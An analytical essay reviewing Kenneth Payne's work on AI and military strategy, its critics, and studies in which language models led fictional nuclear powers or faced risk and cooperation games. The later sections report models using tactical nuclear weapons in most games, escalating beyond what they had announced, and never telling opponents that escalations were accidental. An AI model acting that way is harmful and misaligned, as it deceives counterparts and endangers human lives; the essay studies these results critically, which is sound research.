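Reviewers disagree about how speculative the book is. Shaffer calls it "highly speculative", whereas Cross thinks its conclusions are sound and do not go too far. The publisher quotes a *Military History Monthly* review as saying that Payne argues "with few qualifications". Shaffer and Greer both find him open about the book's limits. Shaffer says Payne concedes that parts of the argument are notional, that its themes are broad and that it oversimplifies evolution.

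These concessions weaken Payne's argument about human evolution more than his argument about AI. For AI to change strategy in the way he expects, people must decide about war in a characteristically human way, and machines must decide differently. It does not matter whether the threat of war produced the human way, because leaders would still fear losses and humiliation even if archaeologists proved that the Pleistocene was peaceful.

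But Payne's claim that AGI would lack human social habits does depend on evolution. Greer notes that some researchers regard parts of human psychology as "cognitive gadgets", which children acquire from the society around them. If they are right, a machine might acquire the same habits from human writing, and Payne would have much less reason to expect AGI to approach strategy in a way alien to humans.

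A similar objection is that Payne's evidence comes largely from Western subjects. Human minds can all differ from a machine's even if they also differ from one another. But the difference would be larger in some countries than in others, and a machine could also learn the biases that people acquire through learning.

Payne has since written about culture with Theo Farrell, who studies how national cultures affect strategy. In the Carnegie Council interview, Payne warned that outsiders who write about culture easily fall into stereotypes. He then said he doubted that China could compete with American AI over the longer term, because he thought American society was better at nonconformism and innovation. That judgement seems open to the charge of stereotyping too.

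Shaffer also says the book sometimes neglects ethics. Payne more or less agrees, and told the Carnegie Council that he had "kind of stayed away from that" because ethics already took up about 90 per cent of the discussion. He also said that he considers AI in combat inevitable.

Payne's predictions about speed and surprise can be right whether or not autonomous weapons are moral, but ethics and law also affect how much governments delegate to AI. At present, commanders are responsible for giving lawful orders, and subordinates must refuse unlawful ones. Payne doubts that an officer who uses an autonomous weapon as instructed is responsible if it does something unexpected. He suspects that responsibility lies more with the manufacturer and the government. A government that expects to be blamed may delegate less than military advantage alone would suggest, which could slow the changes Payne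 predicts.

### Does AI change war, or do organisations?

Greer says on his blog that a theory of strategy needs organisation science as well as behavioural science. In the book, Payne predicts that AI will change how armed forces are organised, but several other scholars are more interested in how organisations determine what AI does.

In *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power*, Michael Horowitz (2018) calls AI an enabling technology, like electricity or the combustion engine, with uses far beyond any single weapon. His preferred precedent is the aircraft carrier. The British invented it in 1918 and planned to use its planes as spotters for their battleships. The Japanese and American navies used it as a mobile airfield instead, and transformed naval warfare. Horowitz concludes that the effect of a technology depends on what it costs to adopt and how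 far it disrupts the organisation adopting it.

Horowitz's work casts doubt on Payne's expectation that slightly better algorithms will bring dominance. Horowitz argues that if military AI remains close to commercial AI, it will spread quickly and the first country to use it will gain little. If it depends on secret defence research or very expensive computing, the leaders will keep their advantage for longer. He does not claim to know which will happen.

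Horowitz's example of the machine gun raises a similar doubt about Payne's claim that AI favours attack. The gun helped attackers when only one side had it. Once both sides had it, along with barbed wire, it helped produce the trench stalemate of the First World War. AI may also favour attackers only until defenders have comparable systems.

Payne has the better argument here, though, because AI, unlike electricity, can choose targets. Horowitz explains which countries are likely to benefit from AI, but comparing it to electricity does little to explain what happens when software makes a choice that an officer used to make. He also limited his article to narrow AI over about two decades, so he and Payne do not really disagree about AGI.

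Paul Scharre, a former US Army infantryman now at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, also stresses institutions. Hoffman (2023) reviews Scharre's book alongside Payne's next one in *Four Battlegrounds and I, Warbot*. Scharre's four battlegrounds are data, computing power, talent and institutions, and he considers the Pentagon's purchasing bureaucracy the greatest barrier to using AI. He expects the armed forces that best combine human and machine decisions to be the most effective.

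Payne and Scharre disagree about whether countries are in an AI arms race. Payne told the Carnegie Council that Scharre rejects the term because AI has so many civilian uses. For example, an algorithm that spots tanks in a forest could be retrained to spot tumours on a scan. Payne replies that AI could still have a large effect on fighting power, and that nobody knows how large or who will benefit most. Each country therefore invests because it fears what the other may have, and its investment frightens the other in turn. Payne's reply is convincing, because a country's civilian uses of AI don't make its military uses less threatening to its rivals.

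For the same reasons, he expects little from arms control. Governments would struggle to agree on which part of a system to ban, because AI already helps select the information an F-35 pilot acts on. A country could also cheat by uploading software that makes a human-controlled weapon autonomous, and inspectors would find this hard to detect.

James Johnson (2020), in *AI, Drone Swarming, and Escalation Risks in Future Warfare*, is closer to Payne. He argues that swarms of AI-enabled drones could force nuclear powers to choose between using their weapons and losing them. In later work, Johnson doubts that machines can do a commander's job reliably, but expects commanders in a crisis to defer to them anyway. Machines would then become strategic actors because of human psychology. Payne's case for a revolution would hold even if AI were a poor strategist, as long as frightened people trusted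 it.

The most direct challenge comes from Anthony King, a professor of war studies at the University of Exeter, in *AI, Automation, and War* (2025). Kaushik Roy, reviewing it in StrategyPage's *Book Review*, says King looks only about five years ahead and expects AI to play no significant part in national strategy. AI processes data much faster than people, but a human still has to judge the political consequences of a strike and persuade diplomats and superiors. King thinks AI has given power to technology companies and to entrepreneurs such as Elon Musk, rather than to machines.

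King also disputes the idea that AI makes war faster. In Ukraine, sensors have made even small troop movements visible, so an army has to destroy the enemy's surveillance before it can advance. He compares the result to the attrition of Verdun. This adds to the evidence from Ukraine that attackers do not have an advantage today.

King interviewed 126 people in defence, government, think tanks and the technology industry for the book, according to Alnajar, a reviewer at Kennesaw State University. Alnajar welcomes the book as a corrective to "speculative futurism" but finds an unresolved tension in its evidence from Gaza. Israel had produced 50 to 100 targets a year before its Gospel system sharply increased the rate. A human may still approve each strike, but has less time to judge each one when there are many more to approve.

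### Who uses Payne's work?

King cites Payne as an eloquent voice for the view that AI will automate strategy, and groups him with Henry Kissinger, the former US secretary of state. On King's reading, Payne sees AI as a possible cure for the fear, pity and hatred that distort human command, and war becomes a contest between computers. Payne does believe that machines would decide without human emotion, but King goes too far in attributing to him the idea of war between computers. In his 2018 book, Payne worries about what machines would do without human motives, and by 2021 he said plainly that people would continue to fight wars and make strategy.

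Payne has also tried to influence policy. *Artificial Intelligence in the Integrated Review* contains the evidence he gave to the British government's review of security and foreign policy. Giving evidence does not show that ministers acted on it. His influence is easier to see in academic debate, where even King, a critic, treats him as a leading representative of one side.

### What changed in *I, Warbot*?

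Payne is more cautious about machines as strategists in his next book, *I, Warbot: The Dawn of Artificially Intelligent Conflict* (2021). Hoffman quotes the book's prediction that machines will make "incredible combatants, but limited strategists" (page 181) and Payne's view that war "will remain something that is done by and to humans" (page 84).

Payne based this on the cognitive scientist Margaret Boden's distinction between three kinds of creativity. Exploratory creativity means searching for new possibilities within existing rules. Combinatorial creativity means joining familiar ideas in a new way. Transformative creativity means changing the rules, or solving a problem that nobody has faced before. Payne credited AI with only the first two. AlphaGo, the program that beat a world champion at Go, found moves that surprised experts, but the game's rules and aim never changed. Making the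 aircraft carrier the centre of the fleet, when it had previously supported battleships, is closer to transformative creativity.

Payne thinks strategy needs the third kind because opponents change what the war is about and how they fight it. He thinks it also needs empathy. He told the Carnegie Council that machines struggle with questions such as what an enemy intends and how hard it will fight to keep what it has. He expected people to keep answering these questions for the rest of his lifetime, and thought AGI was "a very long way" off.

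Both judgements came before the release of ChatGPT in late 2022. Hoffman reports Payne's view that an AI program cannot understand a new situation unless someone has programmed it or supplied data for it. That suited systems built for one game or task, but the argument is weaker for language models, which can discuss a crisis that nobody prepared them for, though they may not understand it. The Morning Star, a British newspaper, reports that in *I, Warbot* Payne regards so-called intelligent systems as powerful calculators that do not deserve words such as "mind" or "thought". Yet he told the Carnegie Council in the same year that AI was revolutionary because of the prospect of "non-human minds" making decisions about killing.

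Payne still claimed there would be a revolution. Hoffman says that both Payne and Scharre think autonomous systems are unlikely to change the nature of war, but this simplifies Payne's position. In the interview, Payne said that violence, emotion and chance would remain, while decision-making, which he also counts as part of war's nature, would change. Machines would first make tactical choices, such as how to fly a fighter. They might then take over the operational level, where a commander combines many small actions and decides when to send in reserves. Humans would have to take charge at a "firebreak" somewhere above that level, though he could not say where.

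This qualifies the 2018 thesis considerably. If people still choose the aims of a war and judge the enemy's intentions, most of strategy's psychological basis is unchanged, and the full revolution, as Payne defines it, requires AGI. Until then, AI changes tactics, and those changes could spread to strategy. The two books are compatible, since the first already separated tactical AI from AGI, but the second makes the revolution that depends on AGI look much further away.

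In *I, Warbot*, Payne is more interested in teams of humans and machines. His model is centaur chess, in which a person consults a computer before each move. He thinks such teams could help leaders with strategy.

The book also describes a RAND war game about a crisis in East Asia between China and the United States with its allies. The players were all human, and no computer took part as far as Payne knew, but their instructions told them to imagine that both sides had autonomous systems at the strategic level, with different mixtures of human and machine control. As he recalled it for the Carnegie Council, each side assumed that the other had left more to its machines and would escalate sooner, so each hurried to escalate first. He did not know whether a real crisis would go the same way and called for more experiments.

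## Do today's AI models reason about war as the book predicted?

The book's argument is hard to apply to large language models. Payne's reasons for expecting AGI to differ from people also apply to these models, but the models learned from text written by people who feared defeat, resented insults and held grudges, and may have picked up the same tendencies.

In three studies from 2025 and 2026, Payne gave language models the kinds of decisions he had written about. He found the models more like human strategists than the book would suggest.

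### Do language models gamble to avoid losses?

Payne argues in the book that AI would favour attackers, partly because machines need not share human loss aversion. In *An analysis of AI Decision under Risk* (2025), he tested five models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Every decision offered three options worth the same on average: half a point for certain, an even chance of one point, or a one-in-four chance of two. In a border dispute, these options were to negotiate for half the territory, send matching forces or launch a full military operation. Some prompts described a loss to prevent and others an opportunity to gain.

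| Scenario | Took a risk when facing a loss | Took a risk when offered a gain |
|---|---|---|
| Sports championship | 92% | 11% |
| Maritime crisis | 76% | 45% |
| Border dispute | 75% | 32% |
| Border dispute, in French | 75% | 60% |
| Company merger | 34% | 38% |
| Trade route | 12% | 18% |
| Career change | 12% | 57% |

In the English border dispute, the models risked a military confrontation three times in four to recover territory, but only about one time in three to gain new territory. They rarely went further, choosing the most aggressive option once in more than 700 decisions across the three English-language geopolitical scenarios.

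The merger and trade scenarios had little effect, and the career scenario reversed the pattern. Payne concludes that the bias appears with particular kinds of language, such as that of sport and war. When he gave two of the models the same choices in mathematical notation, they almost always rated the options as equal. This result is less striking than he suggests, because the reasoning he quotes starts from a formula that weighs gains and losses equally, which makes indifference the correct answer.

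The sports result is also hard to interpret. The team was 15 points behind in one version and level in the other, and a team that far behind has good reason to gamble regardless of psychology. More importantly, the experiment measures whether models take more risks when they are losing. It does not measure how much more heavily they weigh a loss than an equal gain, and that extra weight is what made the human attacker more cautious in the earlier example of the disputed territory. Payne calls his experiments the first tests of prospect theory on language models, but *How Personality Traits Shape LLM Risk-Taking Behaviour* (2025) describes a 2024 study that estimated the theory's parameters for GPT-4o and GPT-4-Turbo. That study found weaker biases in these newer models, which is closer to what the book predicted.

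Even so, the military results count against the book's argument that AI favors attack. On this evidence, a language model advising a government would push harder to recover lost land than to take new land, which would preserve some of the defender's advantage. Its advice would also depend on how the briefing's author described the situation, because the same facts can often be presented as a loss or an opportunity. In a border dispute, both governments usually think the land is theirs, so both might receive the advice a model gives to a side that has lost land.

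### Do they cooperate?

Payne also expected AGI to lack human social habits. Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025), in *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, looked for such habits in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. If both players cooperated, they earned three points each, and if both betrayed, they earned one each. If only one betrayed, that player earned five and the other earned nothing.

After each round the match had a fixed chance of ending, and that chance determined whether a good reputation was worth having. Against an opponent who never forgives a betrayal, steady cooperation earns just under 30 points on average and immediate betrayal about 14 if the chance of ending is 10 per cent. At 75 per cent, cooperation earns 4 and betrayal 5.3.

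Payne and Alloui-Cros ran seven tournaments in which language models played against ten standard strategies, including tit for tat, which copies the opponent's last move. Between phases, successful players multiplied and unsuccessful ones died out. Over nearly 32,000 decisions, the language models almost always survived. In their written reasons, the models considered how long the match might last and what kind of opponent they faced. Google's Gemini exploited trusting opponents, OpenAI's models kept cooperating even when it ruined them, and Anthropic's Claude was the most forgiving.

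The models behaved more sociably than the book's AGI, although they were prompted to maximise their scores, not to be sociable. But they were small even for 2025, and each main combination of conditions was tested in only one tournament.

### Twenty-one nuclear crises

*AI Arms and Influence*, the most ambitious of the three studies, had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash lead fictional nuclear powers. Each model played six games against each rival and one against itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. Payne says in *Shall we play a game?* (2026), a post on his Substack, that he wanted to know what the models chose and why.

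On every turn, a model assessed the crisis and its opponent, predicted the opponent's next move, announced what it intended to do, and then chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. Both sides moved at once. The models chose from a 30-step ladder, adapted from Herman Kahn's, that ran from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Actions at the nuclear levels carried a 5 to 15 per cent risk of an accident that would push the action one to three steps higher. Only the side that had the accident knew it was unintended.

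Nine games had no deadline except a 40-turn limit. The other twelve had deadlines of 12 to 20 turns.

| Model | Games with tactical nuclear use | Games reaching all-out nuclear war | Wins without a deadline | Wins with a deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 0% | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 7% | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 14% | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 |

At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 20 of the 21 games, or 95 per cent. The share of games in which both sides made nuclear signals, such as announcing that they were considering nuclear weapons, was also 95 per cent. King's College London's *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026) uses the signalling figure in its headline.

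All-out nuclear war was much rarer. Gemini chose it once, on the fourth turn of a game. GPT-5.2 reached it twice, but only because accidents escalated its less extreme choices. Claude often threatened to destroy cities but never chose to.

Nuclear threats and strikes seldom made the other side back down. Opponents de-escalated after 25 per cent of 268 nuclear-level actions. They did so less often after tactical strikes, though Payne gives the figure as 18 per cent in one place and 14 per cent in another. No model ever chose any of the eight available concessions, even a symbolic one.

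GPT-5.2 changed most when it faced a deadline. Without one, it used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 per cent of its games and lost every game against another model. With a deadline, it used them in every game and won 75 per cent. On the last turn of a race for minerals, it reasoned that there was "no future turn to recover" and launched a nuclear strike.

Payne suspects that GPT-5.2's usual restraint came from reinforcement learning from human feedback, a training method that rewards answers people prefer. He acknowledges that nobody outside OpenAI can confirm this. If he is right, the training made GPT-5.2 slower to escalate but did not prevent it from escalating, and a safety test without deadlines would not have revealed the danger.

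### Which results fit the book?

The models' weak nuclear taboo fits the book's picture of a machine without human emotion. Claude and Gemini treated tactical nuclear strikes as one more way to apply pressure, while GPT-5.2 tried to limit its strikes to military targets. Payne suggests that the models lack the fear that restrained Kennedy and Khrushchev. Another explanation he offers is that the human taboo has held for only 80 years and might break under enough pressure. The study can't settle which explanation is right because no humans played the game, and people who know that nobody will die might use nuclear weapons freely too.

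The book's warning about automated escalation also gets some support. When Claude played itself, the game turned nuclear on the fourth turn and ended on the seventh, even though each copy had good reason to take the other's threats seriously. According to standard deterrence theory, that should encourage caution. The accidents are weaker support because Payne set the rates at which his software produced them. They illustrate how an unintended strike could start a catastrophe, but they don't show how likely one is.

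Other results look much more human. At low levels of escalation, Claude's actions matched its announcements 84 per cent of the time. But in the middle of the escalation ladder, around the nuclear threshold, it went further than it had announced 70 per cent of the time, and its opponents never adapted.

The models also showed some theory of mind. Payne's instructions asked them to assess their opponents, so the assessments alone prove little, but the accuracy of their predictions is better evidence. On a scale that runs up to 1,000, 66 per cent of Claude's predictions were within 50 points of the opponent's action, compared with 59 per cent for GPT-5.2 and 51 per cent for Gemini.

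Their mistakes also resembled human ones. GPT-5.2 repeatedly overestimated its opponents' restraint, a form of the optimism bias that Payne finds in human leaders. The models treated each other's accidents as deliberate, which he identifies as the fundamental attribution error. Some of this suspicion was reasonable, because opponents often deliberately went further than they had announced. No model ever told its opponent that an escalation had been an accident, although the instructions prompted it to consider doing so.

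Concern for reputation appeared throughout the models' reasoning, much as it did among American officials during the Vietnam War. Claude argued in one game that if it backed down, rivals everywhere would learn that pressure worked. However, the models had already been told in several scenarios that allies or rivals were watching for weakness. The prospect theory study is better evidence of a human bias, because Payne varied the wording in that study and measured the effect.

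### Did the game reward escalation?

Edward Geist, a researcher at RAND, argued that the simulation strongly encouraged escalation, according to The Daily Perspective's *AI Goes Nuclear* (2026). That news site published AI-written articles, so it is a poor source for his views, but the game's rules support the objection.

The game's rules make the models' refusal to concede much less surprising. The side that escalated further on a turn gained territory in proportion to how much further it had gone, and a lead of five points won the game outright. Threats to destroy cities had their full value only after someone had used a nuclear weapon. A player who conceded lost ground. One side's gain was always the other's loss, whereas real crises can end in a bargain that leaves both sides better off than war.

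Some prompts also encouraged escalation. In one scenario, the models were warned of an imminent nuclear attack and told that success required "decisive nuclear action". In another, they were told that the government was about to fall and that "all options must be considered". All three all-out nuclear wars happened in these two scenarios.

The scoring helps explain why aggressive models won, but the models also differed in how readily they escalated. When GPT-5.2 played itself in a scenario about alliances, the game lasted 40 turns and neither side went beyond nuclear signalling, even though one side was slowly losing territory. In the same scenario, Claude and Gemini escalated to threats against cities within 16 turns.

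The leaders' personalities raise a similar problem. They were plainly modelled on Kennedy and Khrushchev, one a young, image-conscious president and the other an unpredictable premier of humble origins. When Gemini called its unpredictability a strategic asset, it was partly playing the character it had been given. Payne replies that each model played both leaders and kept its own style. Gemini used unpredictability as a strategy on 29 per cent of turns and GPT-5.2 never did, which gives his reply some support.

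The deadline result is harder to defend. GPT-5.2's six wins against other models all came in its eight deadline games. If wins had fallen at random across its 12 games, this would happen about 3 per cent of the time, so chance is an unlikely explanation. But the deadline games also used different scenarios, some of them about national survival, and Payne concedes that he cannot fully separate the effect of the deadline from that of the scenario. Running the same scenario with and without a deadline would separate them.

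A critic on the forum LessWrong objects, in *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, that the study includes accidents in its figures for what the models did. This clearly matters for all-out war, where only one of the three cases was a deliberate choice. It may also affect the figures for tactical use, because an accident could turn a nuclear threat into a strike. The Daily Perspective made a related mistake when it reported that models escalated beyond their own reasoning in 86 per cent of scenarios. The 86 per cent figure is the share of games in which the software caused at least one accident.

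### Do other studies agree?

Two earlier studies, both from 2024 and summarised in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), also found that language models escalate. Rivera and colleagues ran war games among invented countries in which most models escalated, sometimes suddenly and in rare cases to nuclear use. Lamparth and colleagues compared models with national security experts in a crisis between the United States and China, and found that the models could be more aggressive. The Decoder reports that Jacquelyn Schneider of Stanford, who worked on both studies, said it was as if AI "understands escalation, but not de-escalation". She and her team suspect that training data full of conflict is the cause.

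Jensen and colleagues found less escalation in their own study. They wrote 151 scenarios about nuclear policy and collected about 380,000 answers from eight models, including GPT-5.2. In the escalation scenarios, the models could do nothing, threaten or use conventional force, or threaten or use nuclear weapons. The Chinese models ERNIE and GLM had the lowest and highest shares of answers with either nuclear option, at 8 and 23 per cent. Most of these answers were threats. Gemini chose to use nuclear weapons most often, but in only 1.9 per cent of its answers.

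Part of the gap between this result and Payne's 95 per cent arises because his games gave the models many chances to use a nuclear weapon. The games averaged about 16 turns, or 31 decisions between the two players. If each decision carried an independent 1.9 per cent chance of nuclear use, about 45 per cent of games would include it. The rest of the gap could come from the scoring, the prompts or how each side reacted to the other.

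The benchmark also gives reason to distrust any single run. When Jensen and colleagues asked each escalation question five times, all five answers agreed in only 43 per cent of cases. Adding sentences about a threat to the state's survival and a possible nuclear strike made three of the eight models choose nuclear options more often. Seven of the eight chose these options most often when advising North Korea.

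*Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (League and Dawson, 2026) challenges Payne most directly. League and Dawson, analysts at the American nuclear weapons laboratory Lawrence Livermore, put AI players in charge of two nuclear powers with a border dispute. The players set their own aims and described their moves freely. They avoided war, and avoided it again when one side received new tactical nuclear weapons. They used nuclear weapons only when League and Dawson told that side to settle the dispute on its own terms.

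League and Dawson suggest that escalation may come from the goals a game sets rather than from the models. They ran each version only a few times, and they acknowledge that letting the models choose their own moves may have mattered as much as letting them choose their own aims. But governments also give their advisers goals. If an instruction to win is enough to produce nuclear war, that supports Payne's older worry that a machine given a fixed aim would pursue it past the point where its owners wanted to stop.

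*AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, describes a simulation that links the nuclear games to prospect theory. Its AI leaders tended to use nuclear weapons first when they faced defeat in a conventional war, before their state was close to collapse. GPT-5.2 also gambled when it was about to lose. However, gambling is sensible for any player who will otherwise certainly lose, so a human bias isn't needed to explain either result.

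Researchers disagree about how to use war games that involve language models. Payne thinks they could become a powerful tool for studying crises if calibrated against human behaviour. Matlin (2026), in *Position*, argues that no such game should inform policy without a safety case others can audit, and that for now the games are useful mainly for exposing the models' failures. Payne is also concerned about the advice models give. "No one is giving a chatbot the keys to missile silos", he told Axios in *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026), but models already help shape what human strategists discuss.

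Newer models have since replaced all three that Payne tested. Jensen and colleagues included later versions of Claude and Gemini, but asked them separate questions instead of repeating his game. League and Dawson propose a few hundred runs of one scenario with one fixed model, varying only whether the players have set goals and whether they choose from a menu. These runs would show how much of the escalation comes from the game's design, and repeating them with other models would show how much depends on the model.
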